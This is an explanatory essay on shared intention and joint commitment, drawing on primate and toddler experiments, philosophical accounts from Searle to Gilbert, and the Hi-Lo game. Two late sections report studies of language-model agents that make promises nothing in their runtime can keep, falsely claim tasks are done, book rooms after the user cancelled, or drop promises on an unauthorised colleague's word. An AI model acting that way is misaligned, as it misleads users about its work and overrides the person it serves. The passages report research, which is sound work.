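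In the wild, researchers can observe what chimpanzees do without human interference, but they can't make a chimpanzee that is driving prey in a hunt stop on cue. In a laboratory, the researcher controls the partner, who is usually a human. A human partner can help the apes, because a familiar caretaker doesn't compete with them for food as another chimpanzee might. It can also put them at a disadvantage, because the games and gestures are human ones. Boesch complained that experimental psychologists tend to dismiss observations from the wild as anecdotes.

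Toddlers also appear more collaborative with adults than with each other. Celia Brownell and her colleagues, in another of the 2005 commentaries, reported little evidence that toddlers understand or want collaboration with other toddlers until the end of the second year or well into the third. In an earlier study of pairs of toddlers, children under 30 months almost never used a gesture or a command when their joint activity broke down. *Explaining interindividual differences in toddlers' collaboration* notes that adults are more competent and supportive partners, and that in these experiments they also follow a script. Someone who had seen toddlers only with each other might have concluded that they don't share goals before the age of two.

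The children in most of these experiments also come from a narrow range of societies. Heesen and colleagues note that the evidence on how people react to interruptions comes mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations.

### The dispute in 2025

In his May 2025 encyclopedia entry, Tomasello writes that many comparative studies "have purported to show" that shared intentionality is unique to humans among primates. He says other researchers dispute this and credit great apes with joint commitments, joint attention, conventions and even some linguistic communication.

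His question to them, why apes then have nothing like human culture, is a problem for anyone who thinks apes share goals just as humans do, and less of a problem for those who think apes share goals but lack something else. The linguist Derek Bickerton suggested in 2005 that what they lack is language. In his view, the first simple utterances required hardly more sharing of intentions than apes can manage today, and language and shared intentionality then developed together. If he is right, apes might have simple joint goals without ever developing a human-like culture.

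The experiments on interruptions, rewards and ropes also don't test one part of Tomasello's definition of a joint goal, that the partners know together that they have it. He describes an attempt to test something similar for attention. Chimpanzees and bonobos chose to be closer to a partner after the two had watched the same video than after they had watched different ones. In a further experiment, a human sometimes looked at the subject just as the video came on, so that each could see that the other was watching. Children stayed closer to a partner who had given them this look, but chimpanzees did not. Watching a video doesn't require a goal, though, so these results don't show whether two chimpanzees pulling on a rope know together what they are trying to do.

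## What it takes to share an intention

Two chimpanzees pulling on a rope to get food might each know that the other has the same goal. Philosophers of action ask what more it would take for them to be pulling the rope together. Some think ordinary individual intentions are enough, as long as each partner has the right ones about the other. Others think the partners need a special kind of attitude, or that the pair itself must be able to intend things.

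The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collective Intentionality* (2013) traces the difficulty to two claims that most philosophers in this field accept in some version. The first is that a shared intention is more than a sum of individual ones. The second is that each person's intentions are her own, since people's minds don't merge when they make plans. But if Ana and her fellow cook have only their own intentions, it is hard to see what else could make the soup a joint project.

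### The graduates and their pact

John Searle, in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), argued that intentions of the form "we intend to do this" are primitive, meaning that they don't reduce to intentions of the form "I intend to do this", even combined with each person's beliefs about the others. In one of his examples, a class of business-school graduates has learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which holds that people benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate intends to help humanity by pursuing his own interests, and each knows that the others intend this and know it about him.

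Searle thinks that these graduates have no collective intention. Ludwig (2007) emphasises in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* that each of them intends to act without reference to anyone else. Searle then imagines that the graduates meet before they leave and make a pact to help humanity together, by each pursuing his own interests. They then pursue the same goal by the same means as they would have without the pact, but Searle thinks they now have a collective intention.

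The example confirms that a known goal in common isn't enough, as with the two people racing to open the same box. It is weaker evidence that "we intend" is a basic attitude. After the pact, a graduate also intends that his classmates do their part, and he expects them to count on him. These are new things for an individual to intend and believe, and perhaps they are all that the pact adds. (Margaret Gilbert would say that it also creates a commitment that no graduate can cancel alone.)

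Searle tried to build a collective intention out of individual ones. In his example, Smith pours the ingredients for a hollandaise sauce while Jones stirs. If each intends only to do his own part, Jones may be taking advantage of Smith's pouring. Adding that each intends his part to produce the sauce doesn't help, because each could still be exploiting the other. Searle concluded that each must intend that they make the sauce, and must intend his own pouring or stirring as his part in it. The individual intention matters because the sauce gets mixed only if somebody intends to move his own arm.

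Searle placed each "we intend" in an individual's head, not in a group mind, and accepted that a person could have one while hallucinating everything around him. A man who only imagines a fellow cook could therefore have a collective intention to make soup. Meijers, in *Social Reality, Relations and Searle's Ontological Individualism*, finds this unintelligible. A single person can intend that we perform an opera, but Meijers holds that only "we" can be the subject of "we intend to perform an opera". He adds that people who jointly accept something gain a right to correct one another, and that an attitude inside one person's head can't give him a claim on somebody else.

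Searle has an answer to part of this. A man can believe that he is holding a cup when there is no cup, so perhaps he can think "we are making soup" when nobody else is there. His attitude would then be one person's contribution, and sharing an intention would take at least two such contributions. But Searle would still have to explain how the contributions must be related. Ludwig imagines three inmates of separate institutions who each dream that an angel has ordered them to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners they will never know. They escape, plant explosives on the same day by coincidence, and destroy the bridge. Each was thinking "we", but they don't seem to have destroyed it together intentionally.

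### One soup or two

Ludwig also doubts that acting together requires a new kind of intention. If you are pushing a car and a stranger comes to help, you form new beliefs about him, and you now intend to push the car with him. It is less plausible that you have begun to intend in a different way. Ludwig therefore looks for the difference in what each partner intends. He starts from an ambiguity in sentences such as "we made soup":

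- Separately: for each cook x, there is a soup-making e such that x is the agent of e.
- Together: there is a soup-making e such that each cook x is an agent of e, and nobody else is.

Two cooks in different kitchens can each make a pot of soup separately. To make soup together, they must both be agents of a single soup-making. According to Ludwig, cooks who share an intention to make soup each intend there to be one soup-making of which they are both agents, and they intend it to follow a plan they both have.

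He uses two house painters to show why the plan matters. Both want to use the same brand of paint, so anyone who inferred their preferences correctly would find them in complete agreement. But each believes that the other will insist on a different brand, so each secretly fills the other's can with his own preferred brand. They paint the house with it, as both intended, but they don't intentionally use it together, because each thinks he is tricking the other.

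Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, likewise thinks that joint action needs no special we-intentions, only what he calls a collective end.

### Bratman's conditions

Michael Bratman has developed the most detailed account of how ordinary intentions could combine to form a shared one. He treats an intention as part of a plan. Someone who intends to make soup has stopped wondering whether to make it, ignores dinner options that don't fit the plan, and works out how to get the leeks. In his 1992 article "Shared Cooperative Activity" and his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, Bratman described the conditions under which two people's plans fit together so that they count as acting together. Asarnow explains the purpose of these conditions in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*. The unanswered note in the table comes from the example of Ana's kitchen, and Bratman discusses versions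 of the other cases.

| Condition | A case it excludes |
|---|---|
| Each intends that they both do it | Two strangers walk down Fifth Avenue side by side, each attending only to his own walk |
| Each intends that they do it by way of the other's intention too | A man gets his partner to New York by locking him in the boot of a car |
| Each intends that their detailed plans mesh | Two people set out to paint a house, one determined to make it all red and the other all blue |
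| Each responds to the other along the way | Two people divide up a job, then take no further notice of each other |
| All of this is common knowledge | Ana never learns that her friend has read her note about the soup |

The man with the car intends that he and his partner both go to New York. But the partner's intentions play no part in the plan, and the partner would end up in New York whatever he wanted. Bratman calls this going to New York "in the Mafia sense". If the two shared an intention, the man would want his partner to go as a result of the partner's own intention to make the trip.

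The painters who disagree about red and blue can share an intention before they choose a colour, as long as both are set on finding plans that fit together and neither intends to override the other. They can also have different reasons. Ana may want soup because it is cheap while her fellow cook wants it because it is healthy, and they can still bargain over how much cream to use.

On this account, some willingness to help comes with the shared intention. If the fellow cook intends that Ana do her share, he has a reason to find her a knife, because his own plan fails if she can't do her part. The fetcher would also find her one, but his reason is that she wants soup. Bratman has changed his mind about whether a shared intention always includes this willingness. In 1992 he described two singers who perform a duet although neither would help the other if she lost her place. He accepted that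 they share an intention and denied only that they are fully cooperating. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) cites Bratman's 2014 book for the opposite view, that a shared intention always involves a disposition to help.

### Intending what someone else will do

It is puzzling how Ana can intend that somebody else peel potatoes. The debate usually starts from the work of the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that people can intend only what they believe is up to them. Whether the potatoes get peeled seems to be up to the person peeling them, not Ana.

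Ludwig answers with the more ordinary case of a host who intends that Sue not drink too much at his party. He doesn't control her, but he can hide the bottles or ask about her New Year's resolution, and his intention makes sense if such measures have a reasonable chance of working. Bratman adds to his account the condition that each partner keeps her intention if and only if she believes the other is keeping hers. If Ana knows that her friend will peel as long as Ana still intends to make soup, then Ana's decision to make soup helps settle what her friend will do.

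Sellars thought that influencing others was not enough to share an intention with them. Someone who intends to get others to do something may be treating them much like sticks and stones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such an intention doesn't get beyond her own point of view. Bratman's requirement about the other's intention partly answers this, because Ana is relying on her friend's own decision to make soup, and a stick can't make decisions. Searle and Bratman differ on whether this gives the two women a common point of view or whether each only takes account of the other's.

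### Whether the definition is circular

Bratman's explanation of shared intention is circular if each cook intends that they make soup together and "together" means "with a shared intention." Tomasello's definition of a joint goal faces the same problem, because it requires each partner to have the goal that they act together.

Bratman replies that the intended activity can be described neutrally, in a way that would also fit people who share no intention. As Asarnow explains it, each of the two walkers intends that they both walk down Fifth Avenue, in the sense that two strangers might both walk down it. Their intention is shared because each walker's intention depends on the other's and allows for the other's plans, and because both intentions are openly known to both walkers.

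This works well for walking and cooking. The opportunistic pourer and stirrer make a hollandaise sauce without a shared intention to do so, which is evidence that making a sauce can be described neutrally. It is harder with activities such as making a promise to each other or playing chess, which already seem to involve some understanding between the participants. Bratman might start from simpler descriptions, such as moving pieces in certain ways, and build up from there. That would be laborious, but having to do it in a few cases doesn't make the whole account circular.

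Bratman also claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so a case in which people act together without meeting them would not refute him. Ludwig describes such a case, which concerns common knowledge. Two thieves agree that if the police catch them, neither will confess. Under interrogation, each comes to expect that the other will give in, but both keep silent anyway. Ludwig thinks they intentionally carried out their plan together, although neither believed the other was doing his part. Because the thieves had common knowledge of the plan when they made it, the example suggests that partners can lose common knowledge along the way and still act together, but it does not show that they never needed it.

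### Too much to ask of a toddler

Bratman's conditions are demanding. Ana has to intend that her friend's intention play a part in what they do together, and she has to know that her friend intends the same about Ana's intention. She also has to know that her friend knows this. An 18-month-old who pushes the handle of a tube towards an adult may not be thinking anything this complex. Children usually start to pass the standard tests of false-belief understanding at around four.

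Tomasello and others suggest that doing things with other people helps children learn to understand minds. If so, children must be able to do some things with others before they have that understanding. But joint action of Bratman's kind requires partners to think about each other's intentions and knowledge, so it can't explain how children first learn to think about these things. Deborah Tollefsen raised this problem in "Let's Pretend!" (2005), and Stephen Butterfill developed it in "Joint Action and Development" (2012).

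The argument isn't much of a problem for Bratman, since toddlers may act together in some way that his conditions don't describe. It is more of a problem for Tomasello. Satne and Salice point out that he and Warneken designed their experiments on toddlers with Bratman's conditions in mind, and that Tomasello uses a version of those conditions to explain how distinctively human thinking began.

Tomasello's partial reply is that when two people can both see that they want the same thing, they can rely on common ground and don't have to work through what each thinks about the other's thoughts. They fall back on such reasoning when something goes wrong. But he still holds that they need the capacity for it, which leaves open whether toddlers have that capacity and rarely use it, or don't have it yet. Watching games that go smoothly can't settle this, because toddlers would behave the same way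 in either case.

Satne and Salice also raise an objection about the toddlers who put a toy back in the apparatus after getting it out. They argue that if the child and the adult shared an intention to get the toy, they had already succeeded, so Bratman's account gives the child no reason to start again. But if the shared activity was playing the game, getting the toy out once would not finish it, so the child could have a reason to start again.

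### Lighter accounts

Tollefsen keeps the outline of Bratman's account but replaces its most demanding parts. On her account, children need only see what their partner is trying to do as he does it, rather than think about his plans for the future, and joint attention takes the place of common knowledge. A toddler on a trampoline meets these conditions if she sees that the adult is trying to bounce the block and they are both attending to it.

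In Butterfill's 2012 proposal, two agents have what he calls a shared goal when each acts towards the same outcome and expects it to come about as a common effect of their efforts. Neither has to think about intentions. A shared goal is weaker than Tomasello's joint goal, because the partners don't need to know together that they have it.

Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia go further with the notion of a collective goal, which two people's actions have when they are directed to an outcome together and not just separately. Interlocking intentions of the kind Bratman describes could direct the actions this way, but so could something much simpler in how each person prepares and controls her movements, as when two people lift a heavy pot by its handles and keep it level without thinking about it.

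An account with requirements simple enough for toddlers to meet may also count the fetcher as a partner. He and Ana both act so that there will be soup, and once she knows that he is bringing the pot, each can expect the soup to result from what they both do. If this expectation is enough for a shared goal, then openly helping someone often means sharing a goal with her. The account could exclude the fetcher by requiring each partner to want the soup to come from their joint efforts. The fetcher doesn't want this, because he would be just as happy if the neighbour brought soup.

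### Partners who don't plan

Asarnow reduces the demands on agents in a different way, by dropping the requirement that they plan. He considers agents who want things and act on what they believe but don't form long-term plans, a group that probably includes small children and many animals. He builds up an imaginary creature step by step and asks what two of them could do together.

- To begin with, the creature has beliefs about what others do, but its desires are only about what happens to itself. It can adjust to others, as players do in elementary game theory.
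- It then gains desires about what others do. It may now want most of all that both of them cook, which Asarnow calls a "taste for sociality". Such a creature might urge its partner on, or clear things out of her way.
- Next, it gains desires about what others want. It can want its partner to cook because she wants to, which excludes the man with the car. It can also want to avoid frustrating her wishes, and the two creatures can both know where they stand.
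- Finally, it can make decisions about what to do now or very soon. It is then less likely to wander off because of a passing whim.

Asarnow compares creatures that can't make long-term plans with two people in an example of Bratman's. The two people run into each other at 65th Street, walk down Fifth Avenue chatting, and part at 59th Street. Neither has any plans for the two of them beyond those six blocks. Bratman counts this as walking together, and Asarnow argues that if Bratman is right, two such creatures could walk together as well. They couldn't organise a party, but Asarnow thinks that being brief doesn't make what they do any less social.

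Someone might object that desires are too unreliable, since a creature that wants to walk with another may want something else a moment later. Asarnow answers that people also abandon their plans, yet we don't conclude that unreliable people never walk with anybody. For readers who aren't convinced, he adds the ability to decide.

His account doesn't solve the problem about toddlers, though. The creatures he credits with shared agency have desires about each other's desires and beliefs about each other's beliefs, so they need nearly as much understanding of minds as Ana does. They are simpler than she is only because they don't plan ahead.

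The steps are useful for thinking about apes. Asarnow suggests, without claiming to have evidence, that great apes might lack the taste for sociality, or might have beliefs about what others want but no desires about it. A chimpanzee of the second kind could tell that its partner wanted to pull the rope without caring whether she wanted to. This would fit the 2005 view that each partner in a joint activity wants the other to want it too. The chimpanzee might still want its partner to get some food, so the difference would be neither a simple failure of understanding nor a general lack of concern. Experiments in which chimpanzees help others suggest that they do have desires about what others do, but Asarnow notes that some researchers now attribute the helping to the design of the experiments.

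### Different accounts for different cases

Butterfill argued in 2025 that philosophers have been wrong to look for a single correct account of shared intention. He describes three strategies for explaining it. Bratman builds shared intentions out of individual ones. Others say that two people can have the same intention, much as two siblings can have the same mother. Still others say that two people can make up a new subject with its own intentions, as many small animals make up a Portuguese man o' war. Such a subject could act on preferences that none of its members has. For example, a group might choose a pub although every member would rather go to a wine bar. Some economists' work on team reasoning offers a way to spell out this idea.

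People could try to follow any of these accounts. Two people facing a pile of dirty dishes might think of themselves as having a single intention to wash them, and act accordingly. They might instead work out what the pair would prefer and each do a part of it. If they knew Bratman's account, they could check that they both had the intentions he lists. Butterfill concludes that each account is needed for some cases, because the people in those cases understand what they are doing in that way, and their understanding affects what they do.

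Sceptics could reply that people can be wrong about themselves. If a couple wash the dishes because they believe that they are of one mind, their two individual beliefs may be enough to explain what they do. Butterfill accepts that the couple may be mistaken, but thinks that a theory must include how they see things to explain everything it should. His argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how people understand acting together than as a claim about how many subjects are acting.

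It also applies less directly to toddlers and chimpanzees, which have no theory to follow. Butterfill's practical advice is more useful for them. He wants researchers to say what a theory should explain without presupposing the theory, and then to find out how infants, adults and other species represent what they do together, since they may do it differently. In the interruption experiments, a toddler who brings an adult back to the elevator behaves as Tollefsen's and Butterfill's less demanding accounts would lead us to expect. To show that she also meets Bratman's conditions, an experiment would have to test whether she cares about the adult's own intention, for example by seeing whether she minds if someone forces him to play.

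| Account | What partners need besides inferring each other's goals and helping |
|---|---|
| Searle | An attitude of the form "we intend", and an intention to do one's own part in what "we" do |
| Ludwig | An intention that there be one action with both as its agents, following a plan they both have |
| Bratman | Interlocking intentions, plans that mesh, responsiveness to each other and common knowledge |
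| Tollefsen | A grasp of what the other is trying to do at the moment, and joint attention |
| Butterfill (2012) | An expectation that the outcome will be a common effect of their efforts |
| Butterfill and Sinigaglia | Actions directed to an outcome together, whatever it is that directs them |
| Asarnow | A desire that both act, and that each do so because she wants to, with this out in the open |

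## Commitments between partners

Most of the accounts in the table above describe what partners intend, want or expect. Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who act together also owe each other something. In an example from Gilbert's (2022) *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Marta and José are walking to the bank when José suddenly stops. Marta can rebuke him and demand that he start walking again. A bystander isn't obviously in a position to do either. Gilbert concludes that José has an obligation to Marta not to stop, which for her is the same as Marta having the standing to demand that he go on. The demand may still be unwise, and Marta might do better to ask whether anything is wrong.

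If José had said "I'm going back home" before turning round, Marta might still have felt that he had done something wrong. Gilbert thinks this suggests that José must get Marta's agreement, not just tell her, to leave without fault. She allows for exceptions, such as when Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along chatting, both understanding from the start that either can stop at any time. Someone whose knee gives out will also usually just say that he has to stop.

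Gilbert also thinks that partners can have a collective goal that neither of them wants. Marta may be planning to start a quarrel halfway to the bank so that they give up, and José may be planning to complain about his knee for the same reason. On Gilbert's view they are still walking to the bank together, and that gives each of them a reason to keep walking. On Tomasello's definition they would have no joint goal, since neither has the goal of getting there together.

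### From a joint commitment to an obligation

Gilbert explains all of this with one idea, which she calls joint commitment:

1. Marta and José each openly show that they are ready to commit themselves, together, to walking to the bank, and this is common knowledge between them.
2. They are now committed to acting, as far as they can, like a single agent whose goal is to reach the bank.
3. They made this commitment together, so neither can cancel it alone.
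4. Each of them helped to determine what the other ought to do, so each can demand that the other do it.
5. The commitment isn't made up of their personal goals, so it gives them a reason to walk even if neither wants to go.

Kopec and Miller note that Gilbert treats an appropriate agreement as enough for the first step, and people can make such an agreement in a few words.

The fourth step needs more defence. A woman who resolves to run every morning has determined what she ought to do, but she doesn't owe the run to anybody. If a second person had made the resolution with her, that would explain why she can't cancel it alone, but it is less clear why she would owe that person the run. Gilbert borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand an action with standing is to demand it as in some sense one's own. Gilbert grants that this isn't very helpful by itself, and adds that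 a co-author of the commitment is in a position to call the other to order.

### Whether promises and reliance would do

Michael Bratman agrees that partners usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from ordinary moral principles about promises and reliance. If Ana lets her friend count on her for the soup, knowing that the friend wants to be able to count on her, she shouldn't drop out without a good reason. The same principle applies to someone who lets a neighbour count on a lift to the station, even though they aren't doing anything together. On this view, most joint activities involve obligations, but the obligations aren't part of what makes the activities joint.

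Two singers might perform a duet after each has said that she promises nothing and may stop whenever she likes. If they are singing together and owe each other nothing, obligations can't be essential to acting together. But Gilbert can also explain the case by treating the singers, like Patty and Fred, as partners who have each agreed in advance that the other may leave.

Immoral projects distinguish the two views better. Suppose two men agree to rob a bank, and the driver has second thoughts and goes home. Most people would say that a promise to commit a robbery gives nobody a moral claim to have it kept. According to Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, philosophers commonly think that the immorality of a joint action cancels the participants' obligations to each other or prevents them from arising. They cite Facundo Alonso, who explains such obligations by the partners' reliance on each other. Gilbert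 says that the driver does have an obligation to his partner, though not a moral one. In her view, the partner has the standing to demand that he come back, though morally he shouldn't.

Real robbers probably would feel betrayed, which fits Gilbert's view, although people also feel betrayed when they have no right to. Coerced agreements are harder for her view to explain. Suppose the robber forces a customer at gunpoint to agree to carry the bags. Gilbert has argued that even a coerced agreement creates the kind of obligations she describes. But if the customer runs away and the robber shouts "You said you'd carry those!", the robber hardly seems to have any standing to complain. Gilbert could answer that he does have standing, and that we overlook it because we are so sure he shouldn't use it. That may be right, but she could use the same answer to defend her view against almost any judgement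 about such cases.

### What other people think

Both sides rely heavily on their own sense of what partners owe each other. Gilbert says she bases her claims on informal observation, including of herself, and Gomez-Lavin and Rachar point out that Bratman draws the opposite conclusion from a very similar example. In *Normativity in joint action* (2019), they therefore asked other people about such cases. The results of their six studies favoured the view that acting together inherently involves obligations.

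These results give Gilbert some support, but less than it may seem, because Bratman also expects people to find obligations in everyday cases, where partners rely on each other. Even if the results are correct about obligations, they may not show that a joint commitment creates them.

In a follow-up, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar asked about the particular obligations that Gilbert describes. People tended to think that a partner who leaves should tell the other but doesn't need permission. If so, José only had to tell Marta that he was going home. Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, disputes this reading because the researchers asked whether a partner "should" notify the other but whether he "has to" ask permission. Someone might easily think that José should ask Marta but doesn't have to. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in *Response to Löhr*, present new experiments and still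 conclude that we need a different account of the obligations from Gilbert's.

### Children who say goodbye

Three-year-olds seem to notice whether they have agreed to do something. In a 2009 study by Gräfenhain and colleagues, some children explicitly agreed to play with an adult, while others had an adult simply join in. When another adult tempted the children away with something more attractive, those who had agreed to play were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at their partner or handing her the toy. In a companion experiment, the child's partner stopped playing instead. Three-year-olds reacted more if she had agreed to play, but the agreement made no clear difference for two-year-olds.

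This is a stricter comparison than the one in a study of bonobos. Tomasello points out that the bonobo study compared grooming a partner with grooming or playing alone, so the bonobos may simply have preferred company. The children had company in both conditions, and only the agreement differed.

Kachel and colleagues (2018) had pairs of three-year-olds agree to play a game, then studied how one child reacted when the game stopped. If the partner had stopped on purpose, the child protested. If the partner didn't know how to play, the child tended to teach her, and if the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus. The game stopped in all three cases, so the children weren't protesting just because it had stopped.

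According to Tomasello, children also forgive a partner who excuses himself before breaking a commitment. That fits the survey result that telling a partner is enough, although Tomasello adds that children who want to leave sometimes ask permission. These findings don't favor Gilbert's account over Bratman's, since both would expect the agreement to matter. A child who says "yes, let's play" may have made a joint commitment, but she has also given the adult a reason to rely on her.

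### How apes begin and end

In *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021) distinguish joint commitment as a product, which is the obligation partners feel, from joint commitment as a process, which is the signals they use to enter and leave an activity. An ape might go through the process without feeling any obligation. The researchers looked for the process in 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive bonobos and chimpanzees by checking whether the apes looked at each other or signalled before starting and before parting.

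| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Beginnings with an entry phase | 90% | 69% |
| Average length of the entry phase | 12.7 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Endings with an exit phase | 92% | 86% |
| Average length of the exit phase | 16.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Exit phases in which both exchanged looks or signals | 51% | 39% |

Bonobos were also less likely to go through an exit phase with a close companion than with a distant one, and entry and exit phases between close companions were shorter. This resembles human politeness, since people usually take more trouble over leaving an acquaintance than a sister, but Heesen and colleagues think it more likely that the apes were more alert around animals they knew less well. The difference in rank between partners had no clear effect.

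These looks and signals are much weaker signs of commitment than a protest. In 39% of the chimpanzees' exit phases, only one partner looked or signalled, and an ape might well glance at a strong neighbour before turning its back on him. Exchanged looks were most common after play, which is rough and can turn into a fight. To find something like Marta's rebuke, researchers would have to check whether an ape objects more when its partner leaves without a signal.

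### The convoy

In computer science, Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes developed a formal account of commitment in which communicating with one's partner is central. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs and rules but aren't a team. Convoy drivers are a team, which takes extra effort but lets them share work in a way that can survive some failures and misunderstandings.

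Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, show what happens without a commitment. Alf is leading Bea home in his car until she recognises the way. Each intends to do his or her part as long as the other does, and both know this. Their goals match perfectly, but the convoy can still fall apart:

- Alf realises that he doesn't know where Bea lives. He can't lead her there, so he gives up the goal and speeds off, leaving her puzzled.
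- Bea recognises her street. As far as she is concerned the goal has been achieved, so she pulls over to enjoy the view.
- Neither of these things has happened, but Bea's engine is overheating and she pulls over. Alf concludes that she knows the way and drives on.
- Bea foresees that he might conclude this, so she doesn't dare to pull over.

The last two don't require anybody to be selfish or careless. Each driver infers the other's state of mind from what the other car does, and a car can stop for more than one reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Bea recognises the way on some stretch of road, in which case she will stop. If she doesn't recognise it, there is a 5% chance that her car breaks down. If Alf sees her stop, the probability that she knows the way is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. It would be reasonable for him to drive on, but in nearly a third of such cases he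 would be abandoning her.

Now suppose Bea is committed to flashing her lights once she knows the way, and remembers to do so 95% of the time. If she stops without flashing, the probability that she knows the way falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.045), or 10%, and Alf should turn back. Because of her commitment, the missing flash is evidence that she doesn't know the way, and Alf can use it without being any better at reading drivers than before.

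### Joint persistent goals

Levesque and colleagues start from the commitment of a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal isn't yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and keeps wanting to until it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be. It may also give up the goal if its reason for having it disappears.

The obvious way to extend this to two agents, replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout, is too strict. (Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that the partners may be wrong.) Suppose Ana alone discovers that the leeks are rotten and no soup is possible. She has to give up the goal, but a joint goal would require both cooks to keep it until they mutually believed it was impossible. So by this definition they never had a joint goal, simply because Ana found out before her partner did.

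To repair this, Levesque and colleagues introduce a weak goal. Ana has soup as a weak goal if one of three things is true: she doesn't believe it is ready and still wants it, she believes it is ready and wants both cooks to know, or she believes it is impossible and wants both to know. Two agents then have a joint persistent goal when:

1. they mutually believe that the goal isn't yet achieved;
2. they mutually believe that both of them want it;
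3. they go on mutually believing that each has it at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that it is achieved, is impossible or has lost its point.

When Ana finds the rotten leeks, she stops trying to make soup and is now committed to telling her friend. Meanwhile, the friend can go on peeling because she can rely on Ana to tell her if she is wasting her time.

In the 1990 version, partners can treat a goal as pointless only once they mutually believe that their reason for it is gone. In a version from lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone, an agent who privately finds the goal irrelevant also has to tell the team. If the soup was for Ana's sister and the friend hears that the sister has already eaten, the friend can't just put down the peeler and go home without telling Ana. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes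 a similar problem in offices, where AI agents can keep using an old plan left in a shared folder after it has stopped mattering.

Under a joint persistent goal, unlike Gilbert's joint commitment, Ana doesn't need her friend's permission to give up if the soup can't be made. She only has to tell her friend before she stops. But if she just no longer wants soup, telling her friend isn't enough unless the two had made Ana's appetite part of their reason for cooking.

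The definition also doesn't create an obligation. If José gets bored and wanders off, he hasn't broken any rule in this theory. The theory implies instead that he and Marta never had a joint persistent goal, whatever she believed. Levesque and colleagues concede that they offer no way to recognise a real commitment or avoid deception, and they assume that partners can always communicate eventually. Their theory gives engineers a description of a reliable partner, but explaining Marta's annoyance would require a theory more like Gilbert's.

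### Promises that nobody can keep

Language-model agents now often make commitments to people. If an assistant runs only when the user writes to it, it cannot keep a promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow." *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment, meaning a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. In the terms of the convoy example, the goal was impossible from the start, and the agent should have said so instead of promising.

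They gave models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in setups with different tools. They counted empty commitments as failures, along with false reports that something was already done and promises that the agent could have kept but never acted on, for instance by leaving an available reminder tool unused. With no tools and no information about their runtime, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mainly because it declined or asked questions. GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled all the responses, including its own.

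When the smaller models had no suitable tool, telling them what they could and couldn't do after the conversation ended cut their failures nearly in half. It made no difference when they had a scheduler. The rates don't measure how often users encounter such promises. Tang and colleagues searched two large collections of real chats for such requests, but none passed their review, so they wrote about half the requests themselves and took the rest from voice-assistant and customer-support data.

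### Who can cancel a promise

On Gilbert's account, Marta and José can call off their walk only if both agree. A promise usually binds only the one who makes it, and the person it was made to can cancel it alone. If an office assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, Alice can release the assistant from that promise, but her colleague Bob can't. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models respect this rule. In 1,440 scripted office chats, they varied who cancelled a promise and how, and then had the condition for acting on it come true.

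The models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the promise in 69% of runs after Alice had cancelled it. It would acknowledge her message and then book the room a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Some of this was forgetting, since Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol also dropped promises in 31% and 17% of runs, respectively, when nobody had cancelled them. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, every model except GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs.

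Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions explaining who may cancel a request. The larger models mostly stopped dropping promises on a colleague's word and asked Alice instead. Qwen3.5-9B kept booking rooms that Alice had cancelled, probably because it had trouble remembering the cancellation rather than knowing the rule. When the agents kept a written record of their commitments, four of the five models that tried it stopped making this kind of mistake.

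In some of the chats, Alice had named a colleague to decide for her, and the colleague cancelled. The agent was then right to drop the promise, but Alice might still be expecting a room. Without the added paragraph, GPT-6.1 Sol never told her about the cancellation, and none of the other five models did so in more than 19% of runs. With the paragraph, GPT-6.1 Sol told her in 88% of runs.

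## Why knowing each other's preferences may not be enough to coordinate

Ana and her friend have agreed to cook together tonight but haven't decided what to make. Each has to buy half the ingredients on her way home, from a different shop, and neither can reach the other. If both shop for soup, the evening is worth 10 to each. If both shop for salad, it is worth 5. If one buys leeks and the other buys lettuce, they can't make either dish, and both get 0. Both women know all of this, and each knows that the other knows it.

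| | Friend shops for soup | Friend shops for salad |
|---|---|---|
| Ana shops for soup | 10 each | 0 each |
| Ana shops for salad | 0 each | 5 each |

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo, and it is surprisingly hard to explain why Ana should buy leeks. Suppose she thinks her friend will choose soup with probability p. Soup is then worth 10p to her and salad 5(1 − p), so soup is better only if 10p > 5(1 − p), or p > 1/3. Her friend is in the same position and will choose soup only if she thinks Ana is more than 1/3 likely to. The payoffs alone don't give either of them a reason to expect the other to choose soup.

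The problem remains even if both cooks are rational and know that they both are. A rational cook who expects her partner to buy lettuce will buy lettuce too. Both choosing salad is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only her own choice, since switching to soup would reduce her payoff from 5 to 0.

Caring more about each other doesn't help either. If each woman values the other's reward as much as her own, the payoffs become 20 and 10, but the threshold is still 1/3.

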